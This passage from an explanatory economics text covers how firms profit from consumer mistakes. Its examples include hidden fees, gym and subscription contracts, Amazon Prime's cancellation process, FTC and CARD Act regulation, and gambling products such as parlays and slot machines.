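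If the product is worth $110, revealing brings in almost $10 per customer, more than the $5 from hiding, so some firm will reveal and the price will fall to $100. If the product is worth $104, revealing brings in at most $4, so all four firms hide. With ten firms, each would make only $2 from hiding, so one of them would reveal. More competitors therefore help customers when the product is worth more than it costs.

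But if the product is worth only $95, no informed customer would pay enough to cover its cost. A firm that told customers the truth would lose them, so hiding it remains profitable however many firms compete. The paper therefore finds that firms can deceive customers most reliably about products worth less than they cost to provide. The profits may attract more firms, which spend the money on advertising and commissions.

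A product can also be wasteful compared with a better one. Heidhues and colleagues apply this idea to actively managed mutual funds, which charge higher fees than funds that track an index. Sophisticated investors buy the index fund, so they put no pressure on the active fund's fees. A company that explained those fees to its naive customers would mostly send them to the index fund, where competition leaves little profit. A large enough share of sophisticated customers protects everyone in the hotel model, but not in this one, because here they can buy a different product.

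The paper makes a similar argument about credit card borrowers who are time-inconsistent and underestimate how much interest they will pay. A cheap debit card might serve them better, but a bank that explained this would lose its most profitable customers.

### Tests on real customers

The best evidence that hiding a fee is profitable comes from StubHub, a website for reselling event tickets. In January 2014 it began showing buyers the full price upfront, including its own fee of about 15 percent. *Price Salience and Product Choice* (Blake, Moshary and colleagues, 2020) analyses an experiment that StubHub ran on several million users in August 2015. Half of US visitors, chosen at random, continued to see full prices, while the other half did not see the fee until the checkout page.

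Visitors who saw the fee late spent about 21 percent more over the experiment than those who saw full prices from the start, and they were 14 percent more likely to buy. Those who bought also chose more expensive seats, and Blake and colleagues attribute at least 28 percent of the extra revenue to this upgrading. The visitors' clicks suggest that the fee surprised many of them. On an event's page, 28 percent of visitors who had not yet seen the fee selected a ticket, compared with 24 percent of those who saw full prices. On the final page, where the fee appeared, only 19 percent completed the purchase, compared with 33 percent of those who had seen full prices. Not enough visitors backed out to cancel the effect of drawing more of them in.

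Experience with the site reduced the effect only a little. Showing fees late still raised spending by 15 percent among visitors with at least ten recorded visits. Buyers also did not seem to hold the late fee against StubHub, since those who bought under it were about 3 percent less likely to have abandoned the site a year later. This comparison is weak evidence, because buying a ticket also taught people whether StubHub was reliable.

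After the experiment, StubHub moved the whole site to showing fees late in the purchase. It had shown them upfront for over a year and a half and stopped once it measured what this cost, as the view that competition preserves mistakes would predict. But the experiment compared two displays on one website, not two rival sellers. Because the fee was compulsory, the experiment also cannot show whether informed customers would stay and avoid it, as they do in the hotel model. It does show an effect that the model leaves out, which is that a hidden charge can make people buy more, and buy more expensive things, than they would if they saw the full price from the start.

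The effect may not occur in every market. Blake and colleagues describe a study of over 34,000 customers of a German cinema that hid its surcharge for 3D films until checkout. More customers started a purchase, but more also dropped out when they saw the total, and the two changes cancelled out. A cinema customer usually has one film in mind and can easily judge whether it is worth the total, whereas a StubHub user who dislikes the total has to go back and compare dozens of seats again.

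Auctions on eBay offer another test, because a bidder who expects to pay $4 for shipping should bid $4 less. Morgan and Hossain (2006), in *Plus Shipping and Handling*, sold matched pairs of CDs and Xbox games with different shipping charges. A low opening price with a high shipping charge brought in more bidders and more revenue, unless the shipping charge was excessive. In further experiments, Hossain and Morgan (2006), in *Shrouded Attributes and Information Suppression*, found that this advantage disappeared when they revealed the charges. It also disappeared when eBay began to display shipping fees prominently, and sellers' average revenue seems to have risen.

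Brown, Hossain and Morgan (2010), in *Shrouded Attributes and Information Suppression*, found that raising a hidden shipping charge on eBay increased the seller's revenue, but that a seller with a low charge did better by disclosing it. This second result supports the view that markets correct mistakes. The curse of debiasing doesn't apply here because a bidder who learns about a compulsory shipping charge cannot keep the low price and avoid the charge. The results therefore fit the model's prediction that disclosing a charge can be profitable when it is hard to avoid.

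### Whether capped fees come back

If hidden fees only subsidise other prices, banning them should make those other prices rise. In the hotel example with α at 0.6, suppose a regulator caps the extras at $5. All guests would then buy them, and competition would raise the room price from $88 to $95. Myopic guests would save $8 and sophisticated guests would lose $2, but guests would still pay the hotels $100 each on average. If the advertised price is stuck at a floor, a cap reduces the firms' profits instead of raising that price.

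The CARD Act of 2009, which restricted credit card fees in the US, provided a test of this. Banks could no longer charge a fee for exceeding a credit limit unless the customer had agreed to such fees in advance. The law also capped late fees, which had often been about $40, at $25 in most cases and $35 for customers who had already paid late recently.

*Regulating Consumer Financial Products* (Agarwal, Chomsisengphet and colleagues) studied 160 million accounts at the eight largest US banks. It compared consumer cards with small business cards, which work similarly but were not covered by the law. Fees on consumer cards fell by about $58 a year per account for people with credit scores below 660, and by about $8 for everyone else. This amounts to $11.9 billion a year in savings nationwide.

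The banks do not seem to have recovered the lost fee income. Agarwal and colleagues found no rise in interest charges and no fall in lending. Their best estimate of the offset is about zero, but they can confidently rule out only an offset of more than 61 percent, and they had just two years of data after the law. They also cite a study of a cap on the fees that banks collect from shops for debit card payments, which found that banks made up about 30 percent of the lost revenue. Even so, Agarwal and colleagues' results suggest that card companies had been keeping much of the fee income, as they would with a price floor, instead of passing all of it on to other customers.

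Lower late fees did not make people pay late more often. About 8 percent of accounts incurred a late fee each month before the law, and the share then fell gradually at a similar rate for both types of card. People who had been weighing the fee against the trouble of paying on time should have paid late slightly more often once the fee fell. The customers who paid it had probably forgotten the due date or had no money.

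It is less clear how much credit card users subsidise each other. Customers who pay in full each month borrow for free until the bill is due and may collect rewards, much like the sophisticated guest who gets a cheap room. Before the CARD Act, about 10 percent of borrowers with credit scores below 620 paid in full, compared with about 75 percent of those with scores above 800. So people with low scores paid the most interest and fees relative to what they borrowed. But some of that covered the risk that they would not repay, and a low score can reflect a low income as easily as poor foresight. The study of the CARD Act measured what customers paid, but not whether one group's fees funded another group's rewards.

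Gabaix and Laibson describe one offer that would produce such a transfer. Chase let new customers move an existing debt to its card at 0 percent interest, but the small print allowed it to put their repayments towards that debt first. Meanwhile, anything they bought with the card built up interest at the normal rate. A sophisticated customer could move the debt, never buy anything with the card, and get a free loan.

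### Rules about disclosure

The CARD Act also tried to change behaviour by requiring monthly statements to show how long repayment would take at the minimum payment, and the monthly payment that would clear the debt in three years. The share of account holders who paid at about the three-year rate rose by 0.4 percentage points, from 5.3 percent. Agarwal and colleagues estimate that this saved customers at most $57 million a year in interest, about a two-hundredth of what the limits on fees saved them.

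Displaying shipping fees prominently on eBay worked much better than putting repayment figures on card statements, probably because bidders saw the fees while still comparing offers. Cardholders received the repayment figures after they had borrowed, and those who banked online often had to open a copy of the statement to see them. Some cardholders may also have known what the debt was costing them and still preferred to spend the money.

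Ticket fees are a good target for rules that make sellers show the full price while people are still comparing offers. According to Deceptive Design, a website about manipulative interfaces, the attorney general of Washington, D.C. sued StubHub in August 2024 over its hidden fees and countdown timers. In May 2025 a Federal Trade Commission rule began requiring US sellers of live-event tickets and short-term lodging to show the total price, including compulsory fees, whenever they advertise a price. A rule like this removes the main disadvantage of honest pricing, because a seller that shows its full price no longer has to compete with sellers that leave out part of theirs.

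It does less about optional extras. A hotel has to include a compulsory resort fee in its advertised price, but a guest may still forget that she will need to park. Gabaix and Laibson doubted that any simple disclosure could cover a bank account, which has thousands of possible services and fees and no single figure like the cost of a printed page. A regulator can limit the charges directly, as Singapore did when it capped hotels' markup on international phone calls at about 20 US cents. Gabaix and Laibson were wary of such limits because they thought price controls often backfire, but they wrote before the CARD Act.

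## Subscriptions and contracts that profit from misjudged self-control

A gym can state every price openly and still profit from its members' mistakes. A new member knows the monthly fee, but she may overestimate how often she will go and how quickly she will cancel if she stops going. In *Contract Design and Self-Control*, DellaVigna and Malmendier (2004) worked out what contract a profit-seeking firm would offer such customers. They predicted that gyms would charge little per visit, credit card companies would charge a lot for borrowing, and both would make it hard to leave.

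### Why gyms don't charge for visits

Suppose a visit gives a gym member health benefits worth $10 later and costs the gym $4 to provide. She could go on ten days a month, and the effort of going is equally likely to be anything between $0 and $10. Her β is 0.6, so on the day she values the later benefit at only $6.

If the gym charges $4 a visit, she goes only when the effort is below $2, or about twice a month. When she signs up, though, everything is still in the future, and she would like to go whenever the effort is below $6. Free visits solve this problem because, on the day, she then goes whenever the effort is below $6. That is about six times a month, as often as she would have planned to go at $4. The gym can recover its costs through the membership fee.

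| Member | Price per visit | Visits expected | Visits made | Most they would pay to join | True value of joining | Gym's profit at that fee |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sophisticated | $4 | 2 | 2 | $10 | $10 | $10 |
| Sophisticated | Free | 6 | 6 | $42 | $42 | $18 |
| Naive | $4 | 6 | 2 | $18 | $10 | $18 |
| Naive | Free | 10 | 6 | $50 | $42 | $26 |

The gym makes $8 more from either member by not charging for visits, but for different reasons. The sophisticated member pays for help in keeping to her plan. The naive one pays for ten visits and makes six. If a is the cost of a visit, b the later benefit and β̂ the member's own estimate of her future β, the most profitable price in this example is

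p = a − (1 − β̂)b − (β̂ − β)b

The first discount, (1 − β̂)b, offsets the bias that the member knows about, as a commitment device. The second, (β̂ − β)b, exploits the bias that she doesn't know about. The whole $4 discount is commitment for a sophisticated member, whose β̂ is 0.6, and exploitation for a naive member, whose β̂ is 1. An outsider who sees only that visits are free cannot tell which kind of member the gym designed the contract for.

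The harm depends on the membership fee. A gym with no rivals can charge the naive member $50 for a membership worth $42. If competition pushed the fee down to the $24 that six visits cost the gym, both members would gain $18. *Contract Design and Self-Control* finds more generally that time inconsistency makes customers worse off only if they are naive.

When the pleasure comes first and the drawback later, b is negative and the most profitable price is above the firm's cost. A sophisticated customer may welcome a high price because it helps her resist temptation, while a naive one doesn't expect to pay it often. Suppose a credit card holder expects to borrow twice a year but will borrow six times. She would accept an extra $5 charge each time she borrows in return for $10 off the annual fee, so the lender would collect $30 in exchange for the $10 it gave up.

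With automatic renewal, a member can also misjudge how soon she will cancel. Suppose she stops going, and cancelling would take $10 worth of effort. At $70 a month, each day of delay costs her about $2.33. Cancelling today costs $10, but cancelling tomorrow feels like 0.6 × (10 + 2.33), or $7.40, so she leaves it until tomorrow. If she is naive, she makes the same decision every day. A sophisticated member realises that she may keep postponing. She would rather wait two days than cancel now, but she would not wait three, so she cancels within days.

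DellaVigna and Malmendier found contracts like these in industries from life insurance to holiday time-shares. This evidence is weaker than it sounds, because the low cost of an extra visit could also explain why a gym offers free visits. To tell these explanations apart, researchers need to know what customers expected to do and what they then did.

### Loans with large penalties for small delays

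*Exploiting Naïvete about Self-Control* (Heidhues and Kőszegi, 2010) shows that lenders can design contracts in which even slightly overestimating one's self-control is expensive, whereas the gym example suggests that a slight overestimate leads to only a small loss.

A borrower can clear a loan by paying $100 next month or $140 the month after. Her β is 0.7, but she thinks it is 0.75. She expects that next month the later payment will feel like 0.75 × 140 = $105, so she plans to pay the $100. When the month arrives, the later payment feels like 0.7 × 140 = $98, so she waits, and she ends up paying $40 more than she planned because she overestimated her β by 0.05.

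A borrower who knew that her β was 0.7 would foresee the delay and choose a different loan. If she thought it was 0.65, she would also avoid this loan, so underestimating her self-control would do no harm. The overconfident borrower also borrows too much, because she thinks the loan is cheap. She does so even if she is borrowing for something she will enjoy later, such as a home improvement, and feels no temptation to spend today.

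Competition among lenders doesn't fix this, because it lowers the price of the loan that the borrower expects to repay quickly, and lenders make up the difference through penalties. Heidhues and Kőszegi saw the same pattern in American subprime mortgages, which had large early payments and fees for refinancing, and in credit cards that charged interest on every purchase if the customer left even $1 of the bill unpaid.

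Their remedy is to ban large penalties for small delays and let borrowers postpone any amount at a single interest rate. A borrower who slightly misjudges her self-control would then postpone only slightly more than she planned. Lenders objected that the CARD Act and similar rules would reduce lending. Lending also falls in the model, but this is a benefit there because these customers were borrowing too much. However, the model leaves out default, and a very naive borrower could still misjudge the cost of a loan with a single rate.

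### What gym members paid

For *Paying Not to Go to the Gym* (2006), DellaVigna and Malmendier obtained the records of 7,752 members of three health clubs in New England, including every visit they made. In two of the clubs, a standard monthly membership cost $70 to $85, renewed automatically and included unlimited visits. An annual membership cost ten times the monthly fee and expired unless the member renewed it. Anyone could instead buy ten visits for $100.

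The 866 members who joined on a monthly contract with little or no employer subsidy paid an average of $17.27 a visit over their first six months. About 80 percent of them would have paid less with ten-visit passes. Those who joined in the first few months of the study lost an average of $614 out of the $1,423 they spent over their whole membership.

Overconfidence seems to be a large part of the explanation. DellaVigna and Malmendier asked 48 gym users in a Californian shopping mall how often they expected to go in the following month, and the average answer was 9.5. Members of the New England clubs went 4.17 times a month on average. These were different people, so the comparison isn't exact, but a $70 membership would have been a good deal for someone who went 9.5 times a month.

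A sophisticated member might also choose a monthly contract because free visits would help her go, and someone else might dislike paying each time. When DellaVigna and Malmendier asked the people in the mall what they would buy if they expected to go only five times a month, 18 of the 48 still chose the $70 membership over passes that would have cost $50. So part of the $614 may have paid for something members wanted.

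The cancellations are harder to explain this way. On average, monthly members paid $187 in fees for the 2.31 full months between their last visit and the end of their contract. For one in five members, the gap was at least four months. Monthly members were also 17 percent more likely than annual members to stay enrolled beyond a year. This is odd because they had paid extra for the freedom to leave at any time and had gone to the gym less often than annual members in their first months.

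Members on annual contracts lost almost nothing on average compared with buying passes. They went to the gym more from the start, but their contracts also ended by default. The difference suggests that automatic renewal caused much of what monthly members lost.

Present bias alone probably doesn't explain the late cancellations. Members could avoid the next month's fee by cancelling before the 10th. On the 9th, $10 worth of effort would save $70. A member with a β of 0.6 would still value that saving at $42, so even a naive member should cancel. Many people may have forgotten. DellaVigna and Malmendier list limited memory as a possible explanation, although it would not explain why people overestimate their visits.

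### When the payment card expires

Gym members who forget to cancel look much like members who like having the option to go. A researcher could tell them apart by interrupting subscriptions at random and seeing who signs up again. *Selling Subscriptions* (Einav, Klopack and Mahoney, 2025) uses the replacement of bank cards as something close to this experiment. A subscription normally continues until the customer cancels it, but when a card expires or is stolen, the seller usually needs the new card's details, and the subscription ends unless the customer provides them.

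Einav and colleagues used data from a large US card network on ten popular, unnamed services, including entertainment, home security, retail goods and newspapers. They followed about 635,000 subscriptions in which the customer's card was replaced 6, 12 or 18 months after sign-up. The share of original subscribers still paying fell by about 2 percentage points in an ordinary month, but by about 8 points a month around the time of a replacement.

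Customers' spending on groceries and petrol returned to its old level on the new card. This suggests that they had not moved their subscriptions to another card while waiting for the new one, because their other spending should then have moved too.

The size of the drop shows how many people had been paying for something they no longer wanted. Suppose 30 of a service's 100 subscribers have lost interest, and each has an 18 percent chance of thinking about the subscription in an ordinary month. About five of them will cancel that month. If their cards all expire, all 30 will have to decide whether to renew, and none of them will.

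Einav and colleagues estimated this monthly chance of paying attention for each service and found an average of 0.18. At that rate, a person who loses interest makes four or five unwanted payments, on average, before cancelling. The researchers then simulated ten years of subscriptions with and without inattention. The table shows four of the ten services. The month figures exclude people who would have stayed for the full ten years anyway.

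| Service | Monthly chance of attention | Months paid, as estimated | Months paid with full attention | Extra revenue from inattention |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| B | 0.18 | 14.2 | 3.9 | 230% |
| E | 0.13 | 41.9 | 20.3 | 40% |
| G | 0.50 | 23.8 | 20.4 | 14% |
| I | 0.05 | 54.7 | 3.9 | 116% |
| Average of all ten | 0.18 | 34.0 | 13.2 | 87% |

How much a service relies on forgetful customers depends on both how attentive they are and how much they still want the service. Service I had the least attentive subscribers, but about a quarter of them would have kept it even if they had been fully attentive. Service B's subscribers were about as attentive as average, but they had barely wanted it when they signed up and soon lost interest. A fully attentive subscriber would have left after about four months, so most of B's revenue came from people who no longer wanted the service but had not yet cancelled.

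The data would look similar if everyone paid attention but found cancelling a nuisance. On that assumption, the nuisance raised revenue by 120 percent on average, with a range from 17 to 259 percent. But for some services, the nuisance would have to be implausibly large to explain why people stayed. Einav and colleagues think inattention probably matters more, though they call the evidence circumstantial. They also found that people who had taken cash advances on their credit cards, an expensive way to borrow, were less attentive than others.

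Requiring customers to confirm every six months that they want to continue would remove about 45 percent of the extra revenue in the inattention model and 48 percent in the other model. Some people would have to renew services they were happy with, so Einav and colleagues doubt that monthly confirmation would be worth the trouble.

All of these estimates hold prices fixed and include only people who had already subscribed. If customers knew they would forget to cancel, many would not sign up, and sellers might have to charge less. Sellers would then gain much less from inattention than the table suggests.

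### Readers who expected to forget

Miller, Sahni and Strulov-Shlain (2026), in *Sophisticated Consumers with Inertia*, tested this with a large European newspaper. In 2018, about 1.4 million people who reached its paywall saw a trial offer chosen at random. Some trials renewed automatically, while others ended unless the reader renewed. The trials lasted two or four weeks and were free or cost €0.99. Afterwards, a subscription cost €19.99 a month for two months and then €34.99 a month. To cancel, readers had to phone, write or use a contact page.

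Someone who never expects to forget to cancel should treat a trial that renews automatically almost the same as one that doesn't, but automatic renewal reduced the number of readers who subscribed during the trial period by 35 percent. Charging €0.99 instead of nothing reduced it by only 9 percent.

Readers who did accept automatic renewal often kept paying, as the gym members had. For several months after the trial, subscription rates were 20 to 38 percent higher among readers who had seen the automatic offers. These subscribers hardly used the website. Miller and colleagues estimate that an inert subscriber who wanted to leave had about an 85 percent chance of failing to cancel in any month. The implied 15 percent chance of acting is close to Einav and colleagues' average of 18 percent.

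The difference was in what people expected. According to Miller and colleagues' model, roughly half of readers would cancel on time. Of the rest, 83 to 92 percent knew they probably wouldn't, and most of those who knew turned down the offer to avoid the problem.

Those percentages are less certain than the 35 percent drop in subscriptions because the model assumes that people either fully understand their inertia or expect to have none. The percentages also come from a single respected newspaper, where fewer than one reader in 200 subscribed. People might look less closely at an app that charges $3 a month.

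The two studies conflict less than they seem to, because Einav and colleagues observed only subscribers. Miller and colleagues estimate that naive people were up to five times as common among those who took the automatic offer as among all readers. If one reader in 20 is naive, naive readers could make up to a quarter of those who accept. A company's customers can therefore include many people who misjudge their self-control, even if most of the public doesn't.

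Automatic renewal also reduced the number of people who ever subscribed to the newspaper by 23 percent over the whole period. Even in the 20 months after the trials ended, 7 percent fewer people subscribed. The offer may have made some readers distrust the newspaper.

Yet the newspaper's total revenue per reader was always slightly higher with automatic renewal, by about 2.5 cents, though the difference was no longer statistically significant by the sixteenth month. Sophisticated readers limited what the newspaper could gain from inertia, but over 20 months they gave it no clear financial reason to stop using automatic renewal. Readers who would have enjoyed a trial also missed out because they didn't trust themselves to cancel it.

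Among people who took a trial, those with automatic renewal were about 13 times as likely to become paying subscribers for at least a month. Without such an experiment, a newspaper could easily look only at that figure and wrongly conclude that automatic renewal was a great success, because subscription records don't include readers who turn down an offer.

In principle, a firm could offer automatic renewal only to customers who are likely to misjudge themselves. Miller and colleagues tried to identify these customers from readers' earlier behaviour on the site. Their predictions were only weakly useful for deciding who should get which offer, so such targeting would have gained the newspaper little.

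In this experiment, only about 0.1 percent of people who took a four-week trial decided because of it that the newspaper was worth the full price, even though trials are supposed to help people find out whether they like a product. *Automatic Renewal Trials and Rationally Inattentive Customer* (2025) offers another explanation for trials, in which a firm chooses a trial's length to influence how much attention customers give to its end.

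### How Amazon Prime made leaving difficult

Sellers can also make cancelling harder. Interfaces that push people into choices they wouldn't otherwise make are often called dark patterns. A small obstacle is enough to delay a naive customer. Amazon Prime costs $14.99 a month in the US, or about 50 cents a day. A naive customer with a β of 0.6 will keep putting off cancellation if it takes more than 75 cents' worth of effort.

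Cancelling Amazon Prime used to take more effort than joining. The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces consumer protection law, sued Amazon in June 2023. According to its complaint, customers could join with one or two clicks, but cancelling involved four pages, six clicks and fifteen options. Along the way, Amazon reminded them of the benefits they would lose and offered them other payment plans. Amazon called the process Iliad internally, after Homer's epic about the Trojan War. It simplified the process in April 2023, shortly before the lawsuit.

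The FTC also accused Amazon of signing people up without their clear consent. In September 2025, a few days into the trial, Amazon agreed to pay a $1 billion penalty and $1.5 billion in customer refunds, without admitting wrongdoing. It had to provide a clear button for declining Prime and an easy way to cancel. Some customers who had barely used Prime were to receive up to $51 automatically. Automatic refunds were sensible because people who don't notice a monthly charge may not apply for a refund.

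The lawsuit shows how Amazon designed the process, but not how much revenue the extra pages brought in. Many people who gave up cancelling halfway may have decided that they wanted Prime after all. Sellers make the same argument for discounts offered to customers who are about to leave.

Other companies now make money by undoing this kind of inertia. Rocket Money, for example, finds people's forgotten subscriptions and helps cancel them. Epstein argues that people can pay for help with their mistakes, so we would expect such businesses to exist. Unlike a rival seller, they earn money from the customers they teach about their mistakes. But Einav and colleagues note that these companies also sell their services by subscription.

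### What the law requires

A 2010 federal law requires online sellers to disclose the terms of a recurring charge, get the customer's informed consent and provide a simple way to stop the charge. The FTC relied on this law in the Amazon case. In October 2024 the FTC announced a more detailed rule, known as "click to cancel", that required sellers to make leaving a subscription as easy as joining.

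That rule never fully took effect because the Eighth Circuit, a federal appeals court, struck it down in July 2025. McSweeny (2026), a former FTC commissioner, explains that the agency had not properly done the preliminary analysis required for rules with an economic impact of $100 million or more. The court objected to the procedure and did not reject the idea of easy cancellation.

The decision brought back a 1973 rule that covers only plans in which a seller announces each shipment in advance and sends it unless the customer refuses, as some book clubs do. The FTC restarted its rulemaking in March 2026 by asking for public comments. Kelley Drye's *FTC Relaunches Negative Option Rulemaking with New Questions, New Branding* notes that the request created no new duties for sellers and that the previous attempt took about five years to go from this stage to a final rule. Meanwhile, complaints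 about such subscriptions rose from at least 33 a day in late 2020 to more than 90 a day in 2025.

The FTC asked how much people spend on subscriptions they don't use, and whether honest firms are at a disadvantage. The newspaper experiment suggests that the disadvantage may be small for a well-known seller, since automatic renewal drove away readers and brought in little extra money. It could be much larger for a service like B, which would lose most of its revenue if its customers paid attention.

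In the meantime, according to Kelley Drye, states have passed a growing and sometimes conflicting collection of laws, some of which require sellers to send reminders at set times.

A one-click cancel button helps people who have decided to leave but keep putting it off, but not those who have forgotten they have a subscription. If Einav and colleagues are right that inattention matters more than the hassle of cancelling, reminders or a periodic confirmation would probably save people more money than easier cancellation. Requiring a response only from customers who have stopped using a service would spare most of the others the trouble, and a streaming company can already tell which customers have stopped watching.

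The European Union may soon have new rules on this as well. In a 2024 review of EU consumer law, the European Commission listed subscriptions that are excessively hard to cancel among the problems for online customers. The Commission plans to address these problems with a Digital Fairness Act, which the European Parliament and the member states' governments would have to approve.

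## Gambling products and the plan to stop

A person who forgets to cancel a gym membership loses the same amount every month, but a gambler who doesn't leave when she meant to can lose far more in one evening. In 2012 the economist Nicholas Barberis published a model of casino gambling in which people plan to leave if they are losing and stay if they are winning, but then do the reverse. In the model, they abandon the plan because of how they weigh gains, losses and small chances, not because of present bias.

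### Two bets on a coin

Suppose a gambler can bet $10 on a fair coin and then bet another $10 on a second toss. Barberis assumed that people judge risks as described by cumulative prospect theory, which the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman built from experiments. The gambler measures gains and losses from the money she arrived with, and the second $10 won or lost matters less to her than the first. In this example, a gain or loss of $10 counts as 10 points and a gain or loss of $20 as 18. She also gives small chances too much weight and even chances too little, so a one-in-four chance counts as, say, 0.30 and an even chance as 0.45.

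A single bet is worth 0.45 × 10 − 0.45 × 10 = 0 to her, so she has no reason to take it. With two bets on offer, though, she can plan to stop if she loses the first and continue if she wins. This plan gives her a one-in-four chance of winning $20 and an even chance of losing $10, which is worth

0.30 × 18 − 0.45 × 10 = 0.9

So she starts to play. If she wins the first toss, she can keep her $10, worth 10 points, or risk it for an even chance of $20, a gamble worth only 0.45 × 18 = 8.1 points, so she stops. If she loses, stopping leaves her at −10 points. A second bet would either double her loss or cancel it, which she values at only −8.1 points, so she bets again.

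| Final result | Chance under her plan | Chance given what she does |
|---|---|---|
| Wins $20 | 1/4 | 0 |
| Wins $10 | 0 | 1/2 |
| Breaks even | 1/4 | 1/4 |
| Loses $10 | 1/2 | 0 |
| Loses $20 | 0 | 1/4 |

Her plan already covered both results of the first toss, so learning the result was not in itself a reason to abandon it. But her chance of winning the $20 prize has risen from one in four, which she overweights, to one in two, which she doesn't. Judged from the start, her actual behaviour is worth −0.9 points. A sophisticated gambler would foresee this and stay out of the casino unless she could bind herself to the plan.

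On average she makes one and a half bets whether or not she keeps to the plan. So in this small example, a casino that takes a cut of each bet earns nothing extra when she breaks the plan, but it does profit from a naive gambler's decision to come in.

### Gamblers who never stop

Barberis let the gambler make up to five even bets and tried more than 8,000 versions of the gambler's preferences. In *Until the Bitter End*, Ebert and Strack removed the five-bet limit and let gamblers bet in small steps for as long as they liked. Their naive gambler keeps betting until the money runs out, however bad the odds.

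At every moment, the gambler can make a new plan to stop after losing a little more and continue after a gain. The plan offers a small chance of a large win and a likely small loss, which appeals to someone who overweights small chances. When the small loss comes, the gambler can make another plan for the same reason. This happens only if the extra weight on small chances outweighs the gambler's dislike of losses, as it does in the versions of prospect theory that researchers commonly use. With Tversky and Kahneman's original estimates, for example, a gambler treats the 1-in-37 chance of hitting a number in roulette as if it were nearly 1 in 10.

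Real gamblers do stop, and Ebert and Strack call the prediction "arguably too extreme". They say it would fail, for example, at a blackjack table where every hand costs $10,000 and the odds are close to even, because the gambler can't put together a small, lopsided bet. *Randomized Strategies and Prospect Theory in a Dynamic Context* (2014) shows that naive gamblers may also stop if they can leave the decision to chance, for instance by tossing a coin. The prediction still helps identify products that are risky for naive people. Products that always offer another cheap long shot give them the least reason to stop.

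### Planned and actual limits

*Dynamic Inconsistency in Risky Choice* (Heimer, Iliewa and colleagues, 2023; published in the *American Economic Review* in 2025) compares the plans of 187,521 customers of an online broker with their behaviour. The customers were mostly betting on exchange rates with borrowed money, and half of the positions lasted less than four hours. The broker made them set a loss and a gain at which each position would close automatically, but they could change these limits at any time before it closed.

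As in Barberis's model, the most common plan was to set the loss limit closer than the gain limit. This was the usual choice of 46 percent of traders, while 32 percent usually did the opposite. When a position was losing money, traders most often moved the loss limit further away, and when it was making money, they mostly closed it by hand before it reached the gain limit. Allowing for borrowing, the median position opened with a gain limit about 4 percentage points wider than its loss limit and ended with a loss limit about 5 points wider than its gain limit.

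Traders might have had good reasons to revise their limits, such as news about a currency. Heimer and colleagues therefore ran an experiment with no news to react to. People could make up to 26 fair bets of 50 cents each. One group first set limits that they could not change, and 84 percent of those who then played had chosen to stop sooner when losing than when winning. Their average gain limit was about $8 and their average loss limit about $4. Another group decided bet by bet and were over 20 percentage points more likely to continue after losing the first bet than after winning it.

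Some people seem to have known this about themselves. About 95 percent of those with binding limits agreed to play, 13 points more than among those who decided as they went along. But in another experiment, people were just as willing to play when they could override their limits, and 80.7 percent of those who reached a limit then took more risk. Limits that can be overridden may do harm by encouraging people to start and then failing to stop them.

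Both the plan and the later choice depend on distorted weights, so it isn't obvious that the plan is the right one. To look for evidence, Heimer and colleagues asked 160 people, after the first bet, for the most they were willing to win or lose in total, instead of whether they wanted to bet again. People gave much larger figures for gains than for losses, whether they had just won or lost. Thinking about the final result brought them back to something like the original plan, which is a reason to take the plan more seriously than the urge to win the money back.

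### Parlays and what bettors expect to win

Sportsbooks, the companies that take sports bets, sell the long shots that Ebert and Strack's gambler wants. A parlay combines several bets and pays only if all of them win. A standard even bet in the US returns about $1.91 for each dollar staked if it wins, including the stake, so the sportsbook keeps an average of 4.5 cents of each dollar staked. A parlay of four such bets has a 1 in 16 chance of winning and pays about $13.30 per dollar instead of the fair $16, so the sportsbook keeps an average of 17 cents.

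The Stanford Initiative for Financial Decision-Making's *Sports Betting's Rise and the Line Between Entertainment and Problem Gambling* (2026) reports that, in the few states with separate figures for parlays, they account for 60 to 75 percent of sportsbook revenue but only 25 to 35 percent of the money staked. At the midpoints of those ranges, sportsbooks earn nearly five times as much per dollar staked on parlays as on other bets.

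The higher margin on parlays is well established, but it doesn't show that bettors misunderstand them. In *Do Sports Bettors Need Consumer Protection?*, Brown, Grasley and Guido (2025) recruited 444 frequent American bettors who agreed to share their full betting records. On average, the bettors predicted that they would break even, but they lost 7.5 cents for every dollar they bet. The gap between prediction and result was 18 cents wider among people who bet heavily on parlays than among those who seldom did. It is less clear whether parlays cause the mistake or attract people who already overrate their chances.

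To measure self-control, Brown and colleagues offered a bonus of 2 cents for each dollar by which people reduced their betting over the next month. Someone who is happy with how much she bets should value this bonus only for the money, while someone who expects to bet too much should also value it for helping her hold back. By this measure, the average participant would pay about 0.7 cents to bet a dollar less. Separately, 20 percent said directly that they bet too much. Participants also predicted their future betting well, with no sign of the naivety that gyms exploit.

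So the false belief about returns was roughly ten times as costly as the self-control problem. This is surprising because betting looks like the standard case of broken plans. It means much of what sportsbooks earn from mistakes may have little to do with inconsistency. But the experiment measured betting over a whole month, and a person could correctly predict that she will bet $600 this month and still break her plan every Saturday by chasing losses. The participants were also better educated than typical weekly bettors and had fewer signs of problem gambling, so self-control may matter more for other bettors.

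### Slot machines and bonuses

Slot machines often show two matching symbols with the third just above or below the line. In a 2009 experiment, Luke Clark and colleagues found that these near misses felt worse than ordinary losses but made people more eager to play, at least when they had chosen the symbol themselves. But a 2020 review by Jeffrey Pisklak and colleagues found little support for the idea that near misses keep people playing.

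There is better evidence that people misread payouts smaller than their stake. On a machine with many lines, a player might stake $1 and get 30 cents back, with the same lights and music as a win. Mike Dixon and colleagues found in 2010 that players' sweat responses to these losses resembled those to real wins. In later experiments, players overestimated how often they had won. Because this is a mistake about the past, it is fairly simple to fix. Britain has banned online slots from using celebratory effects for payouts no bigger than the stake.

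Faster games increase losses mostly because players place more bets per hour. At 2.5 seconds a spin, the legal minimum for British online slots, a player betting £1 a spin against a 5 percent margin loses £72 an hour on average, compared with £36 at five seconds a spin. Slower games save players less if they play for longer to make up for it, but whether they do is harder to establish.

Bonuses can also keep people playing when they would otherwise have stopped. Suppose an operator gives a customer £10 but requires her to stake it 50 times before withdrawing any winnings. Staking £500 at a 5 percent margin costs her £25 on average, more than the bonus is worth. In January 2026 Britain capped such requirements at ten times the bonus, which reduces the average cost in this example to £5. Researchers know less about bonuses that operators tailor to individual customers. Operators can see who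 has just lost money or stopped playing, but outsiders rarely see who gets which offer. A heavy gambler might also receive more offers because she already gambles a lot, which makes it hard to tell whether the offers increase her gambling.

### Heavy losers and skilled winners

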